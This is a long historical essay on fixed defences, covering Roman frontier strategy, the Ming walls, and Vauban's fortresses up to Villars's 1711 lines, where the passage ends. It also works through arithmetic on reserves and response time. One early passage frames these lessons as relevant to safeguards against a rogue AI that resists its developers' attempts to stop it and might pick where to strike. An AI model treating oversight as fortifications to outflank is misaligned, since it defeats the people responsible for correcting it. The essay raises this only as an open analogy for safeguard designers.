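# Bypassed fortifications and the attacker's choice of where to strike

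## What a fixed defence is for, and what the attacker's choice does to it

A fixed defence is a set of works, such as walls, forts, bunkers, ditches and minefields, that its builder prepares in advance and cannot move. States have built lines of such works along their frontiers and coasts since antiquity. Rome and several Chinese dynasties built them against raiders, Louis XIV's engineers against rival kings, and France against Germany in the 1930s. Russian and Ukrainian troops have dug them in the 2020s.

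All of these builders had to guess, because a defender pours concrete years before an attack, in the places where one looks likely and against the weapons then known. The attacker moves later and can study the defences first. It can then choose another axis of attack (the route and direction along which it sends its force), or keep to the expected route and bring an unexpected weapon. Attackers got behind some lines and broke through others by direct assault, while other lines worked so quietly that they got little credit. People who design safeguards against a rogue AI (an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise, and resists their attempts to stop it) may have the same difficulty, though it is an open question whether such a system has an invader's freedom to choose.

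### What a line can do

A fortified line is unlikely to stop a strong army outright, because the attacker can usually wear down any single point if it has enough time and accepts enough losses. The lines that have stopped attacks outright mostly faced enemies who lacked the tools or the patience for a siege.

Delay is a more modest and often more realistic aim. If a belt of fortifications holds an invader for a week, the defender has a week to call up reservists, bring troops from another front or wait for an ally. Even if the line then falls, it may have done what its builders intended.

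Fortifications also save troops. A garrison behind concrete can hold a stretch of front that would need several times as many soldiers in open country, so the defender can keep few or second-rate troops there and use the better ones elsewhere. This economy of force, as soldiers call it, matters most to a country with fewer men than its neighbour.

Even a weak line gives warning. A wall with a patrol road makes it hard for a raiding party to cross unseen, and an army that has to bring up siege guns or bridging equipment reveals some of its plans. A line can also push the attacker onto another route. In channelling, the defender does this deliberately, making one route so difficult or dangerous that the attacker takes another, for which the defender has prepared.

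Whether a bypassed line failed depends on what its builder meant it to do. It failed if he meant it to close the whole frontier, but it worked if he meant it to free his best divisions for the open flank. In that case, any disaster that followed was due to what those divisions did there.

### Ten sectors and a hundred units

By choosing where to strike, an attacker can heavily outnumber the defender at that point even when the two armies are the same size. Suppose that each side has 100 units of equal quality and that the front has ten sectors. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it puts 10 units in each sector. The attacker masses 60 units on one sector and uses the other 40 to keep the defenders in the remaining nine busy. The sector where an attacker concentrates most of its strength is called its main effort, or *Schwerpunkt* in German. There, the attacker outnumbers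 the defender 6 to 1.

If the defender holds 50 units back as a reserve, a force kept off the line to be sent wherever the attack comes, each sector has only 5 units left, and the attacker's 60 outnumber them 12 to 1. The defender is worse off than before until the reserve arrives, when the attacker's 60 units face 55.

The same calculation works for a reserve of any size. If the defender holds back R units, each sector starts with 10 − R/10 units, and the attacked sector has 10 + 9R/10 once the reserve arrives. Compared with having no reserve, each unit held back leaves the attacked sector a tenth of a unit weaker at the start and nine tenths of a unit stronger later.

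| Units in reserve | Units in each sector | Odds when the attack starts | Defenders in the attacked sector once the reserve arrives | Odds then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 to 1 | 10 | 6 to 1 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 8 to 1 | 32.5 | about 1.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 12 to 1 | 55 | about 1.1 to 1 |
| 80 | 2 | 30 to 1 | 82 | about 0.7 to 1 |

Everything in the last column depends on the reserve arriving in time, which requires a response time shorter than the attacker's breakthrough time. Breakthrough time is how long the attacker needs to get through a sector and beyond it. Response time is how long the defender needs to detect the main effort, decide what to do, and bring reserves to it. If headquarters needs six hours to be sure which attack is the main one, four to agree on orders and eight to march the troops, the response time is eighteen hours. If the thin garrison holds for twenty-four hours,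 the reserve joins it with six to spare. If it holds for twelve, the reserve arrives six hours after the breakthrough, and 50 tired defending units meet 60 attacking units in open country without fortifications.

The sums leave out losses, terrain and morale, and they assume a single main effort. An attacker that strikes two sectors with 50 units each is harder to defend against. If the defender sends its whole reserve to one sector, it has 55 units against 50 there but is outnumbered 10 to 1 at the other.

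*Frederick the Great's Military Instruction to Generals*, which the Prussian king wrote between the War of the Austrian Succession and the Seven Years War, already prescribes the same arrangement for collecting fodder. Infantry forms a chain of posts near the villages, behind hedges and in sunken lanes, while cavalry and more infantry wait in the centre, ready to support any point the enemy attacks. Frederick would rather send the foragers out twice than stretch the chain round too much ground, because a long chain is weak and the enemy can break through it.

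Walls can strengthen a reserve by freeing troops for it, even though the two may compete for the same money. Suppose good works make each defender in the example worth three in the open. Each sector then needs only about 3.3 units to be as strong as 10 were before, so the ten sectors together need about 33, leaving 67 for the reserve. Works can also lengthen breakthrough time. A thinly held fortified line with a strong force behind it is much harder to beat than the same troops spread along the same trench.

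### Route, means and time

The race between response time and breakthrough time begins only after the attacker has chosen where to strike. The value of that choice depends on what the attacker would lose on the other routes. Suppose an invader would lose 10 units on the direct road and 25 on the road through the hills. The defender fortifies the direct road until an invader would lose 40 there. A sensible invader now takes the hills and loses 25. The fortifications have raised the invader's losses by 15, and strengthening the direct road beyond 25 added nothing. The defender can raise the invader's losses further only by strengthening the hill road too, or by posting the reserve behind it. The fortifications on the direct road then serve to channel the invader toward those defences.

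If the hill road costs 60 instead, the invader must attack the works or stay at home, and its choice of route gains it nothing. An attacker benefits from going elsewhere only if some other route costs less than the fortified one. Cost here means everything the attacker cares about, including losses, supply, lost time, the risk of discovery and the political consequences of marching through a neutral country. It also depends on the attacker's aim. Raiders who want cattle can slip through almost anywhere and go home, but an army that means to take and hold a capital needs roads that can carry its supplies, and there are fewer of those.

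The defender has to estimate how hard each approach would be for the attacker, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Frederick's *Instruction militaire du roi de Prusse pour ses généraux*, in a French edition of 1761, gives an example from the battle of Malplaquet in 1709. In Frederick's account, the French marshal Villars lost because he believed that a marsh covered his right, and so left that ground undefended. It was a dry meadow, and Prussian troops crossed it and attacked his flank. Frederick concluded that a general must see everything with his own eyes. He was describing a Prussian success and may well have simplified the battle, but the mistake is a common one.

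An attacker can also take the expected road and beat the works with means they weren't designed to resist. Fortifications are built against particular threats, such as a wall thick enough to stop a certain weight of shot or a ditch to stop infantry with ladders. When the attacker's means change, the time needed to break through can fall from weeks to hours even though the works are unchanged. The defender then loses more than the money spent on the works, because he has usually relied on them to thin the garrison. In the example above, a sector with 3.3 units behind sound works is as strong as one with 10 units in the open. If the works turn out to be useless, the attacker's 60 units face 3.3, and the odds are 18 to 1, three times worse than if the defender had built nothing and kept 10 units in each sector. The defender still has his large reserve, but far less time to use it.

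An attacker who understands the race between breakthrough and response will try to win it both by hitting harder, to break through sooner, and by misleading the defender, to delay the response. Much of Frederick's advice on stratagems has the second purpose. He advised showing the enemy a very wide front, since an enemy who takes the false attack for the real one is lost. He also knew how a defender might see through such tricks. Armies of his day depended on magazines, large stores of grain and fodder, and a general could predict the enemy's campaign from where it placed them. Austrian magazines at Olmütz meant an attack on Upper Silesia, and magazines at Königgrätz meant a threat to Schweidnitz. The French, he added, had once set up depots on both the Meuse and the Scheldt so that nobody could tell which way they would go.

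### A maxim and a byword

Writers usually credit Frederick the Great with the best-known remark on this subject, that he who defends everything defends nothing, but often don't say where he wrote it. Article X of his handbook, on when to send troops away from the main army, contains a similar idea. Frederick writes there that a defensive war tempts a commander to scatter his force. Inexperienced generals are "anxious to preserve every thing", while the better general keeps his eye on the main point and accepts a small evil to avoid a larger one. A careful writer can cite this passage for the idea and treat the famous sentence as a paraphrase.

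The same article opens with a related rule, that whoever divides his force will lose it piece by piece to a larger one. In his French text, Frederick presents this as an old rule of war that he is only repeating.

He backed his advice with his own experience in 1745, when he left Upper Silesia to the ravages of Hungarian troops so that he could keep his army together against the Austrian commander, Prince Charles of Lorraine. He sent nobody to protect the province until he had beaten Charles. Then a Prussian general, Nassau, cleared the Hungarians out in fifteen days. Elsewhere in the handbook he advised attackers to camp where they threaten three or four fortresses at once. If the enemy puts troops into all of them, his army becomes weak enough to attack. If he protects only one, the attacker should besiege whichever is the most defenceless.

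The maxim is too strong if taken literally. In the ten-sector example, putting five units in every sector and fifty in reserve is a fairly good way to defend everything. Frederick also did not object to all detachments. By his account, those he had kept in Upper Silesia at other times were safe because they stayed close to fortified places. He objected to generals who use up their main force on small protections and have nothing left for the battle that decides the war.

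His own case also depends on a condition he did not state. He could give up Upper Silesia for a time because he could get it back, damaged but still his. The people who lived there suffered during the delay. Where a loss is permanent, or where the enemy needs only one success anywhere, a commander cannot give up ground to gain time, and the wish to guard everything looks less like inexperience.

The opposite mistake, trusting too much in one strong barrier, is usually called a "Maginot Line", after the French frontier fortifications that German armies outflanked in 1940. In *The Digital Maginot Line*, Ferguson, a US Army intelligence officer, applied the phrase to autonomous weapons and military AI, warning of a new line "built not with brick and mortar but with algorithms and assumptions". His article describes the Germans going round the French line through the Ardennes forest, but the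 caption to its opening photograph describes them as breaking through it. The phrase is loose enough to cover both accounts.

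## Roman and Chinese frontier walls: stopping raids at the border or absorbing them inside

Rome and Ming China (1368–1644) both had neighbours who came more often to raid than to conquer. A ruler facing such neighbours can try to stop every incursion at the border, which historians call preclusive defence, or let the enemy in and wear them down with successive strongpoints and counterattacks, which they call defence in depth. Preclusive defence protects farmers near the border but requires troops or fortifications along the whole frontier. Defence in depth requires fewer troops but leaves those farmers exposed to raiders who burn barns and steal cattle.

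The modern argument about this choice starts with *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976) by Edward Luttwak, a strategic analyst from outside classics. Luttwak thought the emperors used three systems in turn: client states, preclusive defence and defence in depth. Ancient historians have attacked the book ever since, but they still argue largely in his terms.

### Luttwak's three systems

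In Luttwak's account, the emperors from Augustus to Nero (31 BC to AD 68) protected the empire with client states, dependent kingdoms around its edge. A client king's own army dealt with small raids. In a large invasion, his territory gave the Romans time to bring up the legions, units of 5,000 to 6,000 men, from well behind the frontier, where they also discouraged revolt among the emperor's own subjects. Augustus had only 28 legions, and 25 after German tribes destroyed three of them in AD 9. In *Redefining Roman Grand Strategy*, Kagan (2006) puts Augustus's whole force at no more than 336,000 men, for an empire that ran from Spain to Syria and Egypt. Luttwak admired this economy of force, but it required the emperors to manage the clients constantly with threats, subsidies and occasional expeditions, and the clients' subjects suffered the raids first.

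Between AD 68 and 211 the emperors annexed most of the client states and marked out a physical frontier. They fortified the stretches that had no natural barrier, and some that did, and stationed the legions around the edge. The barriers and their guards were enough against small raids. Troops went beyond the frontier to meet larger ones, and the legions of a region gathered to fight an invasion. This gave people inside the frontier a daily security that the client system had never offered. But the Romans now had to meet every threat themselves and at their own expense, and with the legions spread around the perimeter they had no strategic reserve. By the reign of Septimius Severus, who died in 211, the army had grown to 33 legions and between 400,000 and 450,000 men.

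In the half-century after 235, civil wars and simultaneous invasions on several frontiers broke this system. Defence in depth replaced it, mainly from the reign of Diocletian (284–305). Frontier forts became strongholds that could hold out while invaders went past them. The fortifications channelled the invaders along certain routes, and a mobile army met them somewhere inside the empire. The emperor no longer had to man the whole line, but until the army arrived, Luttwak wrote, only "the point defenses of forts, towns, cities, and even individual farmhouses" contained the damage.

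Luttwak thought the preclusive system was clearly better for society but impossibly expensive. Frederick the Great similarly left Upper Silesia to the Hungarians for a season, but Roman villagers had to accept such an arrangement permanently. The historian Ernst Badian, reviewing Luttwak's book in The New York Review of Books in 1977, described the political result in Luttwak's account, in which ordinary citizens eventually got too little protection to value the empire.

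Luttwak's evidence is thinnest for the last stage, defence in depth. Arther Ferrill, a military historian who broadly supported him, pointed out in a volume for the Association of Ancient Historians that the book stops at the third century, before the main period of that strategy.

### Did anyone plan it?

The archaeologist and historian J. C. Mann doubted that the emperors had chosen their frontiers for defence. He thought the line often ran where an army happened to stand when an emperor gave up his last campaign of conquest. Luttwak had praised the strategic merits of Dacia, an oddly shaped province north of the Danube. Mann's simpler explanation was that Trajan had annexed the kingdom of Decebalus, which already had that shape.

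Benjamin Isaac described the Roman army in the eastern provinces as an army of occupation. Its legions mostly lived in cities, put down revolts, guarded roads and helped collect taxes. He found no general staff, no clearly marked eastern border and no sign of consistent planning, and he argued that emperors went to war for glory or plunder. C. R. Whittaker, working mainly on the Rhine, described frontiers as broad zones where Romans and their neighbours traded and mixed. In his view, barriers such as Hadrian's Wall helped officials control movement and collect customs duties.

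Fergus Millar's history of the Roman Near East may be the strongest challenge to Luttwak's account, because it disputes the order of events. When Luttwak has the emperors settling behind a defensive perimeter, their eastern armies were tightening control at home and invading Mesopotamia. When the Persians attacked in the 250s, they met no defence in depth. The preclusive works in the East came last, after the third-century crisis, when the emperors systematically fortified the desert edge with a line of forts and roads from around Damascus to the Euphrates.

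Badian doubted, on financial grounds, Luttwak's view that Augustus kept his army small by rational choice rather than for lack of money or recruits. Augustus never replaced the three legions he lost in Germany. When he died in AD 14 the troops mutinied, and many of them had served thirty or forty years instead of the twenty he had promised. He could not afford to discharge them, so he probably was not practising economy of force on principle.

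Wheeler (1993), in *Methodological limits and the mirage of Roman strategy*, answered Isaac and Whittaker. He saw no reason an army could not both hold down a province and defend it, and he distrusted arguments from silence because ancient documents survive by accident. He added that general staffs began only in the nineteenth century, so anyone who requires one as proof of strategy must also conclude that Alexander, Hannibal and Caesar had no strategy. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Roman Rebuttal*, Luttwak found it curious that academics who used to ridicule military men were demanding trained staff officers as evidence of strategy.

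Isaac had used the defeat of the consul Papirius Carbo in 113 BC to show that Romans ignored the defensive value of mountains. Wheeler replied that Carbo had first occupied an Alpine pass, but misjudged which way the Cimbri, a migrating northern people, would come, and attacked them only when they went around it.

Kagan concedes that the critics have disproved Luttwak's systems. She thinks they wrongly treated "grand strategy" as another name for a long-term plan. If it means allocating a state's resources among its aims, historians can study it by following the legions, whose movements they can reconstruct from inscriptions and narrative histories. To support a war over Armenia, Nero took two legions from Moesia on the lower Danube and one from Pannonia, higher up the river. He partly filled the gap in Moesia with a legion from Dalmatia and moved one from Spain into the empty Pannonian camp.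 Moesia was still too weak, and by the spring of 68 he had sent it a legion from Syria.

Someone was evidently comparing frontiers and deciding which could spare troops. *Fireside Friday, November 7, 2025 (On the Roman Strategy Debate)* (2025), a post on the history blog ACOUP, uses an even broader definition of grand strategy, under which founding a colony to supply the army and control unruly locals is enough to qualify.

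The transfers also show the drawback of having no reserve. Emperors met each emergency with troops from another frontier, and legions marched slowly, so a province could stay short of men for years. When Trajan drew heavily on the garrisons of the East and the Danube to hold his conquests beyond the Euphrates, he made it easier for a Jewish revolt to break out behind him and spread from Mesopotamia to Egypt and Cyrene, in modern Libya. Kagan's evidence supports the modest conclusion that emperors set priorities and improvised, but it doesn't support Luttwak's tidy sequence.

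### Hadrian's Wall

Hadrian's Wall, which Roman troops began in about AD 122, runs about 117 kilometres (80 Roman miles) across northern Britain, from the Tyne to the Solway Firth. The builders put a small guard post, now called a milecastle, at roughly every Roman mile, with two turrets between each pair of milecastles. Sentries therefore stood about 500 metres apart, so anyone crossing the wall came within about 250 metres of one. Most of the garrison lived in larger forts along the wall.

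Posts at that spacing could catch or deter a small party. A few men might climb over on a dark night, but they would have trouble getting stolen cattle back the same way. The posts were less effective against an army, which could mass at a single point. On Luttwak's reading, the Wall screened out minor raids and gave mobile troops a base for fighting beyond it, while the legions further south dealt with anything bigger.

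The milecastles also had gates, about one every kilometre and a half. This fits Whittaker's view of the Wall as a customs barrier, since builders who only wanted to keep people out would hardly have put in so many. It also fits Luttwak's account, because patrols need a way out. Kagan warns that historians can seldom tell a fort's purpose from its remains without documents. The surviving documents, including the wooden writing tablets from Vindolanda, a fort close to the Wall, suggest that soldiers spent more time on internal security than on defending the border. In practice the two uses overlap a good deal, because if a barrier makes honest travellers use the gates, guards can assume that anyone climbing over elsewhere has bad intentions.

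### Fight, trade or build

Historians have to infer the Roman choice from ruins and troop movements. Ming officials argued over theirs at court for most of a century, and Arthur Waldron reconstructed the debate in *The Great Wall of China* (1990).

The founder of the Ming dynasty, the Hongwu Emperor, relied on a mobile defence, with armies that could campaign in the steppe, eight garrisons near the grasslands and an inner line of forts behind them. His successors gave up the outer garrisons, the last in 1430, largely to save money. The army remained strong until 1449, when Esen, leader of the Oirat Mongols, invaded. The Zhengtong Emperor led his troops himself on the advice of a court eunuch, Wang Zhen. On 1 September, at Tumu, north-west of Beijing, a much weaker Mongol force crushed them and captured him. More than half of the Chinese army died in the campaign.

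The Ming court could now campaign in the steppe, trade with the Mongols or build walls. It no longer had the men and supplies for campaigns. Peace was awkward after Tumu because the captive emperor's brother had taken the throne and his faction had gained from the crisis. The debate centred on the Ordos, the land inside the great northern bend of the Yellow River, from which Mongols raided the provinces to the south. Bai Gui, minister of war from 1467, wanted to drive them out. In 1471 an official named Yu Zijun proposed a wall instead, and Bai objected to the cost.

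Yu won the argument at the end of 1472, after reports that people were fleeing the frontier provinces to escape the levies for Bai's campaigns. He reasoned that a wall would cost less than the offensives and would be a temporary measure while the dynasty recovered. Building the wall still depended on a field army. The Ming general Wang Yue beat the Mongols at Red Salt Lake in 1473, which kept them away long enough for 40,000 men to finish the wall in 1474.

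The work took several months and cost more than a million taels, or ounces, of silver. The study *Temporal and spatial distribution characteristics of the Ming Great Wall* gives the wall's recorded length as about 1,209 kilometres, of which about 1,105 survive. It had some 800 strongpoints, sentry posts and beacon towers, about one every kilometre and a half, which is a third of the density on Hadrian's Wall. In 1482 a large raiding party was trapped among the fortifications, but Ming troops still had to come and defeat it. People along the border took this as proof that Yu had been right.

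Waldron treats the walls as a political compromise, acceptable to officials who could not agree on either war or peace. Proposing them was still dangerous. In 1485 the court approved Yu's plan for another 700 kilometres of wall, from the Yellow River to the hills near Beijing, and his enemies used the cost overruns to force him into retirement that year. More than half a century passed before anyone built on that scale again. Advocating a campaign was riskier still. Zeng Xian, who commanded the Shaanxi frontier, proposed to retake the Ordos and wall it in, and the Jiajing Emperor at first welcomed the idea. Zeng's opponents turned the emperor against it, and the emperor had Zeng executed in April 1548.

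### Did the raids move along the wall?

Critics of the Ming walls say each new stretch only sent the raiders to the next open one, and the sequence of events broadly fits. After the Ming walled off the Ordos, Mongols rode east against Datong and Xuanfu, the two garrisons on the road to Beijing, where the old defences had decayed. Between 1544 and 1549 Weng Wanda, the commander there, built and repaired walls on an enormous scale, in places two, three or four lines deep. Some raiders then turned west into Shaanxi. Others went east, and in 1548 Altan Khan, leader of the Tümed Mongols, struck closer to Beijing than earlier raids had, in hills the Ming had thought too rough to need much fortifying.

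Weng saw the gap and asked for 436,000 taels to close it. The court gave him a sixth of that. Altan Khan attacked Xuanfu several times in 1550, after the court had again refused his request to trade, but could not get past Weng's double line. The garrison at Datong bribed him to leave it alone. He then rode round the end of the walls to Gubeikou, a thinly held pass north-east of Beijing, broke in and raided the city's suburbs. They burned while the court waited for reinforcements. One contemporary source gives 60,000 dead and 40,000 prisoners.

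This campaign is the best evidence for displacement, because the same army tried the strong sector first and then went around it. It also shows that displacement can leave a defender worse off. Weng's walls worked where they stood, but the easiest remaining route led to the capital, and no reserve was close enough to block it.

Elsewhere the claim is weaker. Raiders did not simply abandon the Ordos sector once it had a wall, though those who attacked it in 1482 fared badly. Fighting along the whole frontier was heaviest between 1488 and 1505, averaging more than ten engagements a year. This was years after the Ordos wall went up, and the eastern Mongols were growing stronger. Raiders also did not always know which sectors the Ming had strengthened. After 1550, builders replaced the dry-stone walls near Gubeikou with mortared stone. In 1554 a raiding party came back expecting a repeat of 1550,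 and failed against the higher wall and its defenders.

Raids could also influence where walls were built. Regional commanders built short stretches, sometimes only a few hundred metres long, to meet threats they already faced, so the locations of new walls partly reflect earlier raids. A shift in Mongol politics could change the locations of both. Strong sectors probably did divert large, well-informed raids, but the evidence for this is much better for 1550 than for the decades after 1474.

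The Ming responded to displacement by setting out to close every gap. Between 1569 and 1571, generals Qi Jiguang and Tan Lun built nearly 1,200 hollow brick towers north of Beijing to house soldiers, food and weapons. In 1576 a minor raid got through one small gap near Simatai and killed several senior officers. After that, the builders walled even slopes previously thought impassable. Preclusive defence has no natural stopping point, because any remaining gap becomes the obvious place to attack.

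### The market and the gate

Trade curbed the Mongol raids after walls had failed to. In 1571 the Ming court opened border markets to Altan Khan, and he made peace. The Mongols could now buy much of what they had been stealing, and the frontier was fairly quiet for years. New towers built in the same period may deserve some of the credit, but they only made raiding harder, whereas the markets gave the Mongols a reason to stay at home. Small raids continued whenever raiding was more profitable than trading.

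The next enemy, the Jurchens (later called Manchus) to the north-east, wanted more than cattle. In 1629 their ruler, Hung Taiji, avoided the fortress of Ningyuan by marching through Mongol territory and broke through the Great Wall at Xifengkou. The court brought garrison troops from the west to protect Beijing. Shaanxi was already suffering from bad weather and heavy taxes, and with so many soldiers gone, banditry and rebellion spread there. The unpaid soldiers who remained joined in. Trajan had left his own rear exposed in much the same way fifteen centuries earlier. Li Zicheng, one of the Shaanxi rebels, took Beijing in April 1644 after most of the garrisons on his route had surrendered to him, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself.

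In 1642 Hung Taiji judged that nobody could take the Shanhai Pass, where the main wall meets the sea, and nobody took it by force. In 1644 its commander, Wu Sangui, had some 40,000 men there, between the army of the rebel Li Zicheng and the Manchus. After hearing that Li had ordered the execution of Wu's family, Wu asked the Manchus for help, and on 27 May he opened the gates to them. They routed Li's army that day and seized Beijing on 5 June.

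Waldron has compared the Great Wall to the Maginot Line. David Spindler, an independent Great Wall scholar, thinks the Wall is blamed too much because it is the most visible relic of a much larger policy. Spindler is surely right about 1644, since no fortification can protect a dynasty from the officer who controls its gates. Waldron's comparison fits 1550 and 1629 better, when raiders went around the strong places and broke in where the line was weak.

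## Vauban's fortresses and the Lines of Torres Vedras, 1667 to 1814

Mongol and Manchu horsemen could ride past a fortress because they carried little. European armies of the late seventeenth century had less freedom because they dragged heavy guns, baked bread from flour brought by boat and wagon, and usually meant to keep the land they entered. An enemy garrison in a town they bypassed could raid their supply convoys, so a general normally stopped and took the town.

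Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban (1633–1707), the leading engineer of Louis XIV of France, designed many of the strongest fortresses in Europe and perfected the standard way to capture them. In 1667 he directed the French siege of Lille, then a Spanish town, which fell in about a month. He then rebuilt its defences. According to HistoryNet, the new citadel alone took some 60 million bricks, and labourers finished it in 1674. An enemy army besieged it in 1708.

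### How a fortress worked and how it fell

Cannon could knock down a high medieval wall from a distance, so engineers built lower and thicker ones. *Attack and Defense at the 1704 Siege of Landau* (Clare, 2010) describes Landau, a fortress in the Rhine valley that Vauban designed in 1687. The rampart stood behind a broad ditch and a low bank, which hid most of it from guns on the plain. Bastions, platforms shaped like arrowheads, projected from the rampart. Guns in the sides of each bastion could fire along the front of its neighbours, so attackers could not shelter at the foot of the wall. Detached works stood in or beyond the ditch, including the ravelin, a triangular work between two bastions. Infantry also held the covered way, a sheltered path along the ditch's outer edge. From there a long bare slope, the glacis, ran down to the fields.

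Vauban put the useful range of cannon at less than 600 yards and normally placed them within 400, so his besieging troops dug trenches to protect themselves as they approached.

Cavalry cut off the town, and the besiegers threw up earthworks facing inward against the garrison and outward against any relieving army. Working parties then dug a long trench at night, called a parallel, roughly 600 yards from the stretch of wall that the engineers had chosen to attack. Troops sheltered in it, ready to drive off sorties. Approach trenches zigzagged forward from there, angled so that the defenders could not fire down their length. A second parallel, about halfway to the wall, protected batteries that bounced cannonballs along the ramparts to knock the defenders' guns off their carriages. Sappers dug a third at the foot of the glacis, and the attackers used it to take the covered way and haul heavy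 guns up to the edge of the ditch. These guns broke open the wall, or miners blew it up, and infantry crossed the ditch to storm the gap. Vauban first used the full system at Maastricht in 1673, adapting the parallel trenches of Ottoman besiegers, and the town fell in seventeen days.

His timetable for the whole operation, as military historians usually reproduce it, comes to 48 days.

| Stage | Days | Running total |
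|---|---|---|
| Surround the town, collect materials, build the besiegers' own lines | 9 | 9 |
| Dig from the first trench to the covered way | 9 | 18 |
| Take the covered way | 4 | 22 |
| Cross the ditch of the ravelin | 3 | 25 |
| Breach the ravelin with guns or mines | 4 | 29 |
| Capture the ravelin | 3 | 32 |
| Cross the main ditch | 4 | 36 |
| Breach the main rampart | 4 | 40 |
| Capture the breach | 2 | 42 |
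| Take over the town after it surrenders | 2 | 44 |
| Allow for mistakes, sorties and a brave defence | 4 | 48 |

Many garrisons surrendered before the siege had run its full course. According to *Coehoorn's New Method at Namur, 1695*, a prudent governor surrendered once the besieger held the covered way and could aim his guns at the base of the main rampart, which is day 22 on Vauban's schedule. Some governors fought on much longer, but nobody expected a fortress under a proper siege to hold out indefinitely unless an army came to relieve it. Building a fortress therefore gained a king weeks, and his field army had to make use of that time.

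The length of real sieges differed widely from the schedule. Vauban took the town of Namur in nine days in 1692. The Allies needed 24 days to take it from the same side in 1695, partly because the French had added outworks and installed a larger garrison.

Generals also departed from Vauban's method on purpose. Ostwald (2007), in *Vauban under siege*, compared the theory with practice in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), which Louis XIV fought against Britain, the Dutch Republic and Austria after his grandson inherited Spain. From an inventory of that war's sieges, Ostwald concluded that generals on both sides rejected the engineers' patient approach. At key points they ordered assaults with heavy casualties against their engineers' advice, because they valued campaigning time above their soldiers' lives. This is evidence against the older view that sieges followed a predictable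 schedule, but it strengthens the case that fortresses delayed armies, since the generals would hardly have accepted such losses to save a few days if the days had not mattered.

Storming did not reliably save time. At Mainz in 1689 the Allies dug up to the covered way but still stormed it, suffering 2,000 casualties, and the siege took 47 days. Men also died of sickness and bad food while they waited. Even Vauban hurried when the season was late, and his army took 600 casualties in its third attack on the covered way at Charleroi in 1693. *Coehoorn's New Method at Namur, 1695* covers only a handful of Allied sieges from one war, but in most of them the attackers were slow and suffered heavy casualties.

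### The double line on the northern border

France had no strong natural obstacle in the north, and its strongholds were mixed up with Spanish ones, each needing its own garrison. In 1673 Vauban urged the king to create a *pré carré*, or squared-off field, which meant having fewer fortified places, according to Patrimoine.bzh's *Les fortifications de Vauban*. By his memorandum of 1679, according to Fandom's *Sébastien Le Prestre, Seigneur de Vauban*, France had fifteen fortresses and forts between Dunkirk and Dinant, with thirteen more in a second line. The two lines supported each other, and an invader who took Lille or Tournai still had Douai, Arras or Cambrai in front of him.

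Louis XIV thought the fortresses worth the expense because they could delay an invader. Armies campaigned for roughly six months of the year, until the grass that fed their horses ran out. At 48 days a siege, an attacker could hope to take three fortresses in a season and would often take fewer, so breaking through both lines might take two or three years. In that time a king could raise new regiments or divide his enemies.

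But the double line needed many men. Vauban estimated that garrisons took between 40 and 45 per cent of the French army in 1678, 1694 and 1705. The frontier had too many towns for the walls to free many men for use elsewhere. Every fortress had to face all directions and needed a permanent garrison, although the enemy could besiege only one or two at once.

In August 1704 the Duke of Marlborough, the English commander, and Prince Eugene of Savoy, who commanded for the Austrian emperor, destroyed a Franco-Bavarian army at Blenheim, and the survivors fled to the Rhine. At Landau, on the Rhine frontier, a garrison of about 7,000 men then held up a besieging and covering force more than ten times as large for 77 days. Clare argues that the delay let the beaten army escape and kept the Allies from exploiting their victory the following year, though he also blames the Allies' own quarrels for that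 failure.

Vauban helped channel the 1704 attack on Landau towards defences he had prepared. The south side had the driest ground, and engineers could flood the other approaches from the river Queich, so he expected an attack from the south and strengthened that side. The besiegers dug from the south, in wet autumn weather. A year earlier the French, trying to recover Landau from the Allies, had attacked from the north as well as the south. They captured an outwork on the high ground to the north-west and took the town in 35 days.

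Fortresses could also change hands without a siege. In 1701, Louis XIV's troops marched into the Spanish Netherlands and took over seven fortresses that the Dutch held there by treaty (Nicholson, *Marlborough and the War of the Spanish Succession*, 1955). The new Spanish king was Louis's grandson, and Spanish officials let the French in. As at the Shanhai Pass, the walls were no use against an enemy admitted by the side that owned them.

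### Lille and the march that Marlborough did not make

On 11 July 1708 Marlborough and Eugene beat the French again, at Oudenarde, a few days' march from Lille. Marlborough wanted to leave a force to watch Lille and push on into France, while a British fleet landed troops at Abbeville, near the mouth of the Somme, and supplied the army from the sea. Eugene thought this impracticable until they had Lille as a depot, and the Dutch were also reluctant. Marlborough gave way. In a letter of 3 August, held by the National Archives, he reported that Eugene, the Dutch deputies and the chief generals had agreed to besiege Lille and not to attempt Abbeville yet.

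Historians who admire Marlborough have called this a great missed chance, but the numbers support Eugene. The Allies had about 110,000 men around Lille, and the French had 16,000 in the town and about 100,000 in the field nearby. If Marlborough had left 30,000 to contain the garrison, he would have had 80,000 to face a larger French army at Ghent, astride the waterways that carried Allied supplies. He would also have had to winter in France without a fortified base. The winter of 1708–09 turned out to be one of the coldest on record, although Eugene couldn't have known that in July.

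Surprise might have made up for some of this. A beaten army is slow to react, and Louis XIV might have asked for peace if the enemy had come near Paris. But a landing needed good weather and a port the Allies did not yet hold, and if it failed, they could have lost their only large army in the region.

In 1708 the Allies besieged Lille, the strongest fortress on the frontier. The siege guns came overland from Brussels with some 3,000 wagons. Eugene ran the siege with 35,000 men, while Marlborough covered him with 75,000. In a letter of 7 September, now in The National Archives, Marlborough reported a successful attack on the counterscarp, the outer side of the ditch. The Allies lost about 3,000 men in the attack and gained a few footholds. Later that month a French corps of 22,000 tried to intercept an ammunition convoy from Ostend, and 7,500 Allied soldiers beat it off at Wijnendale. Without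 the convoy, Eugene would probably have had to abandon the siege.

Marshal Boufflers surrendered the town of Lille in late October and held the citadel until December. The siege lasted 117 days by Ostwald's count, nearly two and a half times Vauban's schedule. The Allies lost between 13,000 and 16,000 killed and wounded, and the French about 7,000. With 16,000 men, Boufflers had occupied some 110,000 for a whole season. The French field army wasted much of the time he gained. Its commanders quarrelled, faced Marlborough's covering force in September, and withdrew without fighting.

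The Allies went on to take Tournai in 1709 and then attacked Villars at Malplaquet, where they lost about 22,000 men and he lost 11,000. In 1710 they besieged Douai for two months, suffering 8,000 casualties, and then took three smaller fortresses. *The Siege*, a chapter on eighteenth-century warfare, counts thirty major sieges over the whole war, compared with Marlborough's four major battles.

### A night march in 1711

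Villars now had fewer fortresses in front of Paris, so during the winter of 1710–11 he joined rivers, marshes and the remaining towns with earthworks. The line ran from the Channel coast past Arras and Bouchain towards Namur. People called it *Ne Plus Ultra*, "no further", and Villars kept an army about the size of Marlborough's behind it.

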